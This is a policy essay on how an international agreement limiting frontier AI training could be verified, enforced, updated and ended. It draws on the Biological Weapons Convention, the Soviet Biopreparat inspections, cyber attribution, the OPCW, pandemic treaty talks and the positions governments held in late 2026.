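American and British specialists visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations over the conditions had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that milling machines were for grinding salt.

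The Soviet government demanded visits in return. In December 1991 its team toured four American sites and saw rotting bunkers and derelict filling lines from the weapons programme that the United States had ended in 1969. The team said the remains proved the Americans had kept a capability in reserve.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia formalized the visits in a joint statement, which began the Trilateral Process. Russia agreed to open any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The three governments would then work out rules for military sites. During 1993 and 1994 the Western teams visited four Russian sites and found aerosol test chambers, large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. These findings supported the defectors' accounts, but the teams found no weapons.

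On their return visits, the Russians went to an American animal disease laboratory, a British vaccine firm and two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer let them in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The process was meant to investigate Russia, but it angered Pfizer, and that anger spread through the American drug industry. It made American companies less willing to accept inspections anywhere and contributed to the US rejection of the BWC protocol in 2001.

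The three governments never agreed on access to military sites. Russia wanted tight limits on how long visitors could stay and which buildings counted as part of a site, and its account of the old programme was much less detailed than Washington and London had expected. The three also disagreed about facilities they ran in other countries. By the mid-1990s the Western governments had other priorities in their dealings with Moscow. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans did not answer.

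Drafters of an AI agreement should expect the same demand for reciprocity. If the United States asked to see a Chinese military data centre, China would probably ask to see one used by Anthropic or OpenAI. Drafters could settle in advance how many return visits an accused state may request, and involve the companies that would have to host them. Otherwise a government with a well-founded suspicion might not pursue it, to spare its own industry from return visits.

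### The convention's own procedures

The BWC gives a member that suspects a violation two formal routes. Under Article V, members consult one another, and any member can call a formal meeting to discuss a problem. Under Article VI, a member can take a complaint and its evidence to the UN Security Council, and all members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

Cuba called the first formal meeting in 1997, after accusing the United States of spreading crop-eating insects over the island. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) explains that such meetings settle little because they need consensus, and both the accuser and the accused take part, so either can block a finding.

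Russia used both routes in 2022, after invading Ukraine. It accused Ukraine and the United States of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American money, relying partly on documents its forces had collected in occupied territory. At the Article V meeting in September, most participating states rejected the accusation, but the meeting reached no consensus. In October, Russia made the first complaint under Article VI.

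Russia also drafted a resolution to set up a commission for the investigation. All 15 Council members would have sat on it, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, and it would have reported by 30 November. The draft needed nine votes in favour, but according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022), only Russia and China voted for it on 2 November. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

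The abstaining states gave several reasons. Mexico doubted that any commission could do the work in 28 days. Norway considered it "deeply problematic" that the accuser had written the resolution. It also wanted to protect future requests made in good faith (Norway, *SC*, 2022). India and Brazil said the dispute showed the need for a binding verification protocol.

The UN's disarmament office told the Security Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia replied that the office was relying on Ukraine's own declarations and could not check them. Russia was right about this, although its accusation had little support. Without inspectors, an innocent state also has no convincing way to clear itself.

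Even with nine votes, the draft might have been vetoed. Arms Control Law infers from the Council president's wording that the vote was procedural, so no permanent member could have vetoed it. The wording is weak evidence, because presidents use it whenever a draft falls short of nine votes. In 1945 the permanent members declared that they could veto a decision to investigate. Such a veto would be a serious defect in an AI agreement, because the United States and China could each block an inquiry into themselves.

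In June 2026, the US intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, revived the dispute over Ukraine's laboratories by announcing evidence of American funding for more than 120 foreign laboratories (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program*, 2026). *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* (Raymond, 2026) found that the documents published with the announcement mentioned neither the 120 laboratories nor American funding. An expert in The Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* pointed out that one slide warned of false Russian stories about such laboratories.

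A week later a Russian general called the documents further proof that Ukraine had broken the convention, according to Feshchuk's report for the Russian broadcaster Vesti, *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*. Because no one had made an authoritative finding, either side could reopen the case whenever it was useful.

### Accusations by one government

The US State Department (2025) publishes its own annual judgements of other countries' compliance with arms agreements. According to The Washington Times (2025), in the April 2025 report the department alleged that China's military had continued biological and toxin research with possible military uses, and was using AI in that work. It also raised concerns about Russia, North Korea and Iran. Since 2021 the department has accused Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes.

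The accused governments reject the accusations. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the 2021 edition as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. China has long said that it complies, and it blames the United States for blocking verification.

Outsiders can rarely tell who is right, because much of the American evidence is secret. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), at a US government laboratory, summarises an article in which Al Mauroni and Glen Cross find no proof in open sources of an active Chinese weapons programme. They add that China could turn its dual-use research towards weapons if its leaders chose to. Many countries with a large biotechnology industry share that capability.

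Secret evidence can also be wrong. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ weapons factories. The main source was an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted that he had made the story up. American analysts had never been able to question him properly. Visitors were able to check Pasechnik's account, by contrast, against the buildings he had described, and it held up.

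### Attributing cyber operations

Governments have to establish who carried out a cyberattack, a step called attribution, before they can accuse anyone. Investigators compare the malicious code with earlier samples and trace the servers and accounts that the attackers used. They also look at the attackers' working hours, choice of targets and mistakes, such as reusing a password. Intelligence services may have better evidence from inside the attackers' networks, but they could lose access to those networks if they use it in public.

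Attackers can plant misleading clues. The software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea. Researchers found that the traces were forged, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

Governments usually respond to a cyberattack with a public statement, often made jointly so that the accusation does not rest on one country's word. Indictments and sanctions may follow. After the NotPetya attack of June 2017, Britain and the United States took about eight months to blame Russia publicly. The European Union imposed its first cyber sanctions in July 2020, on six people and three organisations. The sanctions were for NotPetya and other operations, including a Russian attempt to break into the OPCW's network while it was examining the Salisbury poisoning. States would have as much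 reason to hack an AI inspectorate.

The effect of these measures is hard to estimate, because nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against. Suspects rarely face trial unless they travel. In July 2025, for example, Italy arrested a Chinese man whom the United States accused of hacking for China's Ministry of State Security. Public attribution clearly helps potential victims by showing them what to look for. There is much less evidence that it changes the policy of a government determined to continue.

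In February 2024, for example, the United States and four allied countries reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese government, had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. In some cases the hackers had been there for at least five years. American agencies concluded that the group was preparing to cause disruption in a crisis, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying.

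China denied involvement, and its national cyber response centre claimed that American agencies had invented the story. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan. Exposure made the operation more difficult but did not stop it. The FBI had removed the group's malicious software from hundreds of American routers, but researchers later saw signs that the hackers were rebuilding their network.

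A banned training run would be easier to attribute than a cyberattack, since a data centre has an address and an owner. An attack carried out with a published AI model would be harder to attribute. Investigators might identify the model, but anyone could have downloaded it.

### Who judges the evidence

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare how several security agreements have handled suspected violations. The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a case to the Security Council but cannot impose sanctions itself. After an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, the board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until 2005, and the Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006.

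The chemical weapons ban lets members decide by vote if they cannot reach consensus. In 2018 they voted, over Russian objections, to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in April 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Majority voting led to an official finding and a penalty, neither of which has ever been reached under the BWC. It did not produce agreement about the facts, since Russia still rejected the findings.

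In an AI agreement with many members, a technical panel could publish its findings and how confident it was in them. The members, excluding the accused state and its accuser, would then vote only on the consequences. An agreement between only the United States and China would have no neutral majority. The two governments could instead use a confidential commission like the one set up under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. That commission resolved several disputes, but such a body works only while both sides attend. Under the later New START treaty, Russia stopped meeting the Americans after October 2021 and suspended its participation in February 2023.

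Some evidence would have to stay secret. An intelligence agency could reasonably hide a spy's name or how it entered a network, but its word alone should not be enough for a finding of violation. A workable rule would let secret intelligence trigger an inspection but require any penalty to rest on evidence that the panel had examined and the accused state had been able to answer. Under this rule, Curveball's story could have prompted inspectors to look for trucks, but it could not by itself have justified punishing Iraq.

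### How fast a finding has to come

Daley argues that catching a banned training run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The timetable for challenge inspections under the chemical weapons regime shows how tight the schedule would be. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice and may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site. The inspectors can then stay for 84 hours, and have 72 hours after returning to their office to submit preliminary findings. These periods total eleven and a half days, excluding the journey home.

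Suppose sensors raised an alarm on the fifth day of a 17-day training run on 30,000 B200 chips. If another state demanded an inspection at once, the preliminary findings would arrive half a day before the run ended. If the alarm came on the sixth day, they would arrive after it ended.

An AI agreement therefore needs a way to halt suspicious training runs while inspectors investigate. It could require the operator to pause the run within a day and block any copying of the weights until the inspection ends. A pause is reversible, because developers routinely save partly trained models and resume later. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, leaving 30,000 chips idle would cost about $2.2 million a day. The agreement could require an accuser that turned out to be wrong to pay this cost, which would discourage frivolous complaints.

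A state could request pauses just to slow a competitor down, and $2.2 million a day would be a small price for that. Limiting each state to a few requests a year would help, as would requiring the panel to confirm within hours that the sensor data were abnormal.

### Consequences that governments would carry out

Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. Small penalties are more believable than large ones because a state gives up less by imposing them. Bush and Thatcher had strong evidence against Moscow but avoided a public confrontation because it would have endangered their other goals. When Russia stopped New START inspections, the United States took the modest, reversible step of revoking Russian inspectors' visas, but this did not bring the inspections back.

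An agreement could set out the steps in advance, so that leaders would not have to improvise a punishment in the middle of a crisis. One possible sequence is:

| What the panel has | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An abnormal sensor reading | The operator explains it and produces the matching records | 24 hours |
| No adequate explanation | The run pauses, copying stops and inspectors enter | 48 hours |
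| A refusal, or good evidence of a banned run | Closer inspection of all the state's large data centres, and no new chips for the operator | One week |
| A confirmed violation that the state will not correct | Loss of voting rights and market access | A vote within a month |

The first two steps should be automatic, because a vote would use up the time they are meant to save. The later steps depend on who has broken the rules. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, so withholding them would hurt many countries but do little to punish the United States. China can also apply pressure, and in 2025 it restricted exports of the rare earths required for many electronic products. The penalties each side can impose may differ considerably, and the agreement would have to allow for that.

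Once a forbidden model exists, punishing the violator does not remove it. The other side may want permission to train an equally capable one. This might restore the balance if the agreement is meant to prevent a decisive lead. But if the aim is to prevent loss of control, a second dangerous model would increase the risk, and governments would do better to focus on securing the first.

### Whether an unverified ban did any good

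The Soviet case is the strongest evidence against bans without verification. The convention did not stop the largest biological weapons programme in history, and arguably made it more valuable by ensuring the other side had disarmed. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the treaty. The convention also failed to reassure the states that complied with it. Alibekov later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and nobody could show them otherwise until the visits of 1991.

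American disarmament had begun before the treaty, so it cannot be credited to the treaty either. Giordano allows that the BWC may once have been "good enough", but argues that its drafters had state programmes in secure facilities in mind, and that technology has since advanced.

Defenders of the ban can point out that, once evidence emerged, it gave Washington and London a legal basis for confronting Moscow, and gave Yeltsin something specific to admit and prohibit. Without it, a Soviet germ arsenal would have been alarming but lawful. The ban also affects how governments argue. In 2022, even Russia accused others of making biological weapons rather than claiming a right to make its own. The ban gives governments that would gain little from such weapons another reason not to pursue them, and it gives scientists a reason to refuse to work on them or to report those who do.

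On balance the ban probably did good, mainly by discouraging states that were not strongly tempted by biological weapons. It did little to restrain the Soviet Union, which was strongly tempted. The treaty allowed defences, so states that obeyed it could still prepare vaccines in case another state cheated. But some of the confidence it created was false, and a ban that leads governments to neglect those defences could do more harm than good.

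An unverified ban could therefore work for AI uses that governments do not want anyway. An unverified limit on training frontier models would be much riskier, because a state that complied might have no equivalent of a vaccine against a rival's secret model.

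## Bringing states in and keeping the rules current

Most governments will never train a frontier model, so a limit on training would barely affect them. But they would also gain little by admitting inspectors or stopping smugglers from moving chips through their ports. Earlier agreements encouraged such states to join by promising them technology, and members then argued for decades about what the promise entitled them to.

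### The promise in the biological weapons ban

Under Article X of the BWC, members commit to facilitating "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology, and to avoiding hampering one another's development. Bulgaria and other Soviet allies proposed similar wording in 1971. The provision offered something to countries that had never wanted biological weapons and so had little to gain from renouncing them.

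Article III forbids members to help anyone acquire such weapons. The two articles can conflict in practice. A fermenter sold to a vaccine plant could also grow anthrax, so the exporting government has to decide whether to allow the sale.

Many exporters rely on the Australia Group's common lists of chemicals, microbes and equipment that need an export licence. The group first met in 1985, after Iraq bought ingredients for chemical weapons from Western companies. It has grown from 15 countries to 42, plus the European Union, according to *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*, a statement by Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong. Members still make their own licensing decisions, as the Australia Group (2026) stressed after its June meeting in Paris. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Brazil are outside the group and have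 not adopted its lists as adherents.

Critics of the group complain that its members refuse exports in private and seldom explain why, so a rejected buyer cannot fix whatever worried the exporter. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela add that sanctions keep medical and laboratory supplies from them. Exporting governments answer that they refuse very few applications and that sanctions usually exempt medicine. Both sides could be right, because official figures on refusals leave out the orders that suppliers turn down to avoid paperwork or trouble with Washington.

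Some members want the convention to have its own export rules and a body that hears appeals when exports are refused. Exporting governments object that other governments could then overrule them on sales they consider dangerous.

This dispute was still blocking agreement when the BWC working group met in August 2026. CBW Events called it probably the most challenging issue left. Delegates accepted a paragraph on transfer restrictions only after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had said, and they left one of its two sub-paragraphs open. The Nuclear Threat Initiative described transfer controls as "deeply contested" after the session.

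The delegates also disagreed about how to pay for a cooperation fund. They first discussed using members' compulsory contributions, then switched to voluntary ones in search of consensus. The United States then objected to taking money from donors that are not members of the convention, such as the EU. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute by itself if the EU could not.

Members must adopt the working group's whole report by consensus, so a dispute over export licences can also delay the parts on verification and science. Some delegates have privately wondered about moving part of the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no equivalent of Article X. Combining benefits and restrictions in one package gives more states a reason to sign, but it also increases how much any one of them can block.

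### The unfinished pandemic agreement

Governments have faced much the same problem with pandemics. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesia feared that its people would not be able to afford the vaccine.

The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left this problem to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and the companies that used them would share the products. The agreement already sets a target that, during a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of the relevant vaccines, tests and treatments as they produced them, with at least half of it donated.

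The members missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex. Countries cannot start ratifying the agreement until the annex is complete (BSS, *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September*, 2026).

Most of the argument is about whether benefits would be as certain as access. Almost every regional group that spoke at the September talks stressed the need for contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, said ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*).

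African countries want samples and data to stay in the countries or regions that supply them. A manufacturer would sign one agreement for access to the data and a separate contract with the WHO on benefits. Others argue that companies can often get genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan answers that countries share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns to Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

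News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that on 13 November Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian co-chair of the pandemic agreement talks, described considerable progress on both access and benefits. Member states now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*.

Leaving the hardest question to an annex helped governments adopt the agreement in 2025, but it also let any group unhappy with the annex keep the whole agreement from taking effect. AI negotiators will be tempted to postpone decisions on thresholds and benefits in the same way. If they do, they should let the main agreement take effect without the annex.

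### Access to chips and models

Countries without frontier developers already want a share of the technology. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China and co-sponsored by more than 140 states, on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

American policy has shifted between restricting AI chip exports and allowing them. The United States limited exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that let 18 close partners buy freely and capped sales to most other countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. A government that joined an AI agreement to get chips would want protection against such reversals.

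The comparison with pandemics fails on bargaining power, because a country where a new virus appears has something that drug companies need, while few countries have anything that a frontier AI developer cannot do without. The exceptions include Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. Most others can offer electricity, sites for data centres and help against smuggling. They may therefore get less than they ask for and have less reason to enforce a limit that mainly protects the leaders.

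Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies both help their members with peaceful uses, and suggest that an AI body could share safe applications. If the body shared a model's weights, a state that later cheated or left would still have them, as North Korea kept its nuclear knowledge. Access to a model on the developer's servers is easier to withdraw, but the developer could then see what a member's hospitals and ministries were asking.

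Article X also suggests that an AI agreement should make specific promises. It could specify how much computing time members receive, who pays for it and how soon a government must explain a refusal. Article X's promise of "the fullest possible exchange" was easier to agree on, but members had no way to tell whether anyone had kept it.

### How many states to include

With 189 members, the BWC can support a rule that nearly every government accepts, but its broad membership also means slow negotiation among very unequal delegations. When the August talks split into parallel groups, some smaller delegations could not follow every group because several had only one person available most of the time.

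A small club can act faster. The Australia Group describes itself as "agile and responsive" in updating its lists. Countries outside a club can also follow its rules. Kazakhstan has followed the Australia Group's since 2015. But these countries have no say in the rules, and some will suspect that the members are protecting their own industries.

In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Such a group could help track chips, but its purpose is to guard against China, which makes it a poor starting point for an agreement that needs China as a member.

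A limit on frontier training could start with the United States and China, since most of the leading developers are in those two countries. Two governments can settle details that the 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention would argue about for years. But the agreement would depend on their relationship, as New START inspections depended on relations between the United States and Russia. Companies could also move their training to a third country.

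The most practical way to set a training limit is probably to start with an agreement between the US and China and quickly add the states that make chips or host large data centres. An agreement on biological misuse needs nearly every country from the start, because a terrorist could use a published model anywhere.

### Who gets a vote

Wasil and colleagues compared how five security agreements divide power among their members:

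| Agreement | Who decides | How they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) | A board of 35 states, 13 of them chosen for advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected | Usually by majority |
| Chemical weapons ban (OPCW) | A council of 41 states, with seats for each region and for large chemical industries | Usually by two-thirds |
| START treaties | American and Russian officials | Both sides must agree |
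| Wassenaar Arrangement | All participants | Consensus |
| Biological weapons ban | All members | Consensus |

The nuclear and chemical bodies give extra weight to the states with the most advanced industries and reserve other seats for the rest of the world. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar balance for AI. The leading states would be unlikely to accept a board that could outvote them on everything, and other states would have little reason to accept one that only the leaders controlled.

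The Wassenaar Arrangement shows the danger of requiring consensus. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked updates to the control lists, and the other participants had no procedure for expelling it. Some of them introduced controls outside the arrangement instead, which kept the controls current but meant there was no longer a single list that everyone followed. An AI agreement therefore needs a way to suspend a member and to update technical rules without that member's consent.

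### Five-yearly conferences and a science body

The BWC's members review the convention about every five years, with conferences due in 2027 and 2032. The working group's chair has said that some reforms should take effect at the 2027 conference, warning that another round of preparation could delay them until 2032.

Guterres told the working group on 7 December that the convention has no permanent body to assess scientific developments, according to The Brussels Times. The group's draft would create one. Scientific experts would serve as individuals rather than as government representatives, and temporary groups could study particular subjects. In August, delegates agreed that members would receive an annual report and each review conference a five-year compilation.

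The members had not settled what would happen to an expert who hid a conflict of interest, or how far the new bodies would work by consensus. Even if they settle both, the scientists will only give advice. The scientists could warn within a year that a rule was out of date, but changing it would still require the members' consensus. A single objection can block consensus, and Iran and Russia had both raised objections in recent sessions.

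The BWC can survive this slow procedure because its ban depends on purpose. An AI agreement with numerical limits could not.

### How often an AI annex would need changing

Suppose an annex sets a compute threshold, and efficiency improves g-fold a year. If members want to revise the threshold before the computation needed for a given ability has fallen to 1/D of its original level, they have ln D / ln g years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, and at half that rate, this gives:

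| Fall in the computation needed (D) | Time at sixfold a year | Time at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 3 times | 7.4 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 25 months |

At the faster rate, the fall between reviews would be by a factor of about 2.4 if reviews took place every six months, and nearly 7,800 if they took place every five years. At the slower rate, the fall over five years would still be by a factor of about 240.

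Other parts of an annex would go out of date at different speeds. Tests of dangerous abilities probably also need a review every six months, since new models can quickly make an old test too easy. A yearly review should be enough for a list of controlled chips, because manufacturers take longer to replace chips. The banned purposes could be reviewed at a conference every five years.

Existing procedures for technical changes vary a good deal in speed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change the executive council recommends goes through if no member objects within 90 days. If one does, all the members decide. The additions covering Novichoks took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. If the computation needed for a given AI ability fell sixfold a year, it would fall about 56-fold in that time.

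The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a better procedure for this purpose. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the members voting can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The change binds every member about six months later without further ratification.

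An AI agreement could adopt this rule with a shorter delay. The United States and China would probably insist on limits to what others could impose on them, so the treaty could restrict how far a vote can change the threshold, for example by allowing at most a tenfold reduction a year. That would be enough to keep up with a sixfold gain. Any larger change would need both countries' consent.

Frequent revision also requires staff who understand frontier models, and AI companies pay such people very well. Wasil and colleagues cite a 1946 American report on controlling atomic energy, which warned that a job limited to policing would attract few talented people. They suggest also giving an AI agency some constructive work. Sharing useful applications with members could therefore help the agency recruit staff as well as members.

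### When the agreement ends

Finke reviewed the exit terms of eight sets of agreements, including the BWC, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None included conditions for ending its limits once they had achieved their purpose. The terms mostly covered states that wanted to leave early.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement to cap training compute. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

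A government may accept a temporary limit more readily than a permanent one. But Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the final years preparing to race, and that lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. Also, if the cap ends whenever members fail to agree, a state that wants it gone only has to reject every proposal, while if the cap stays until they agree, a state that benefits from it can do the same. Small automatic increases, which members could vote to stop, would give both sides more reason to negotiate.

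Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement could start catching up. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. Most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites require longer notice.

Four months' notice of withdrawal, like the NPT's three, could be too short for the remaining states unless the agreement also limits how many chips a member may gather. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, and one state's notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the others had until the end of 1936 to prepare. That period was useful because warships took years to build. For AI, the limit on chips would probably matter more than the length of the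 notice.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. This would make the agreement look firmer, but Finke also recognises that a government that wanted to leave might then cheat. No state has ever used the BWC's withdrawal clause. The Soviet Union stayed in and broke the rules secretly, which was worse for the other members than leaving openly would have been.

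### Where governments stood in early December 2026

By autumn 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Their governments still wanted different things from an agreement.

The American position left room for narrow limits. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). The two statements are compatible if guardrails mean hotlines and human control of weapons, but they would be hard to reconcile with inspectors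 in American data centres.

Members of Congress had proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law, so the United States could not yet use them as the basis for international rules.

China supports cooperation on safety and wants the UN to be the main channel. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. These proposals appeal to countries that want access to AI, and they would give China more influence over the rules. They do not show whether China would admit foreign inspectors, which matters more for a limit on training.

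The EU already has binding rules for AI companies, so an agreement with similar duties would require fewer changes there than elsewhere. But its leaders worry about falling behind. At their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promoted seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). A low cap on training could make such centres much less useful.

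States that want UN rules most clearly support limits on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for more talks on these weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. But voting for talks commits a government to very little, and there has been no comparable vote on limiting the training of frontier AI models.

On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He cannot make governments meet that deadline, and his term ends on 31 December. A year would be enough for a short political commitment but looks far too short for a treaty with inspections, given that the pandemic talks took more than three years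 and still left out the annex.

A treaty would also need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, or 67 votes if all 100 senators attend. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but in 1999 it rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests, with only 48 votes in favour. If negotiators agreed on an AI treaty by Guterres's deadline, it would reach the Senate just before a presidential election year.
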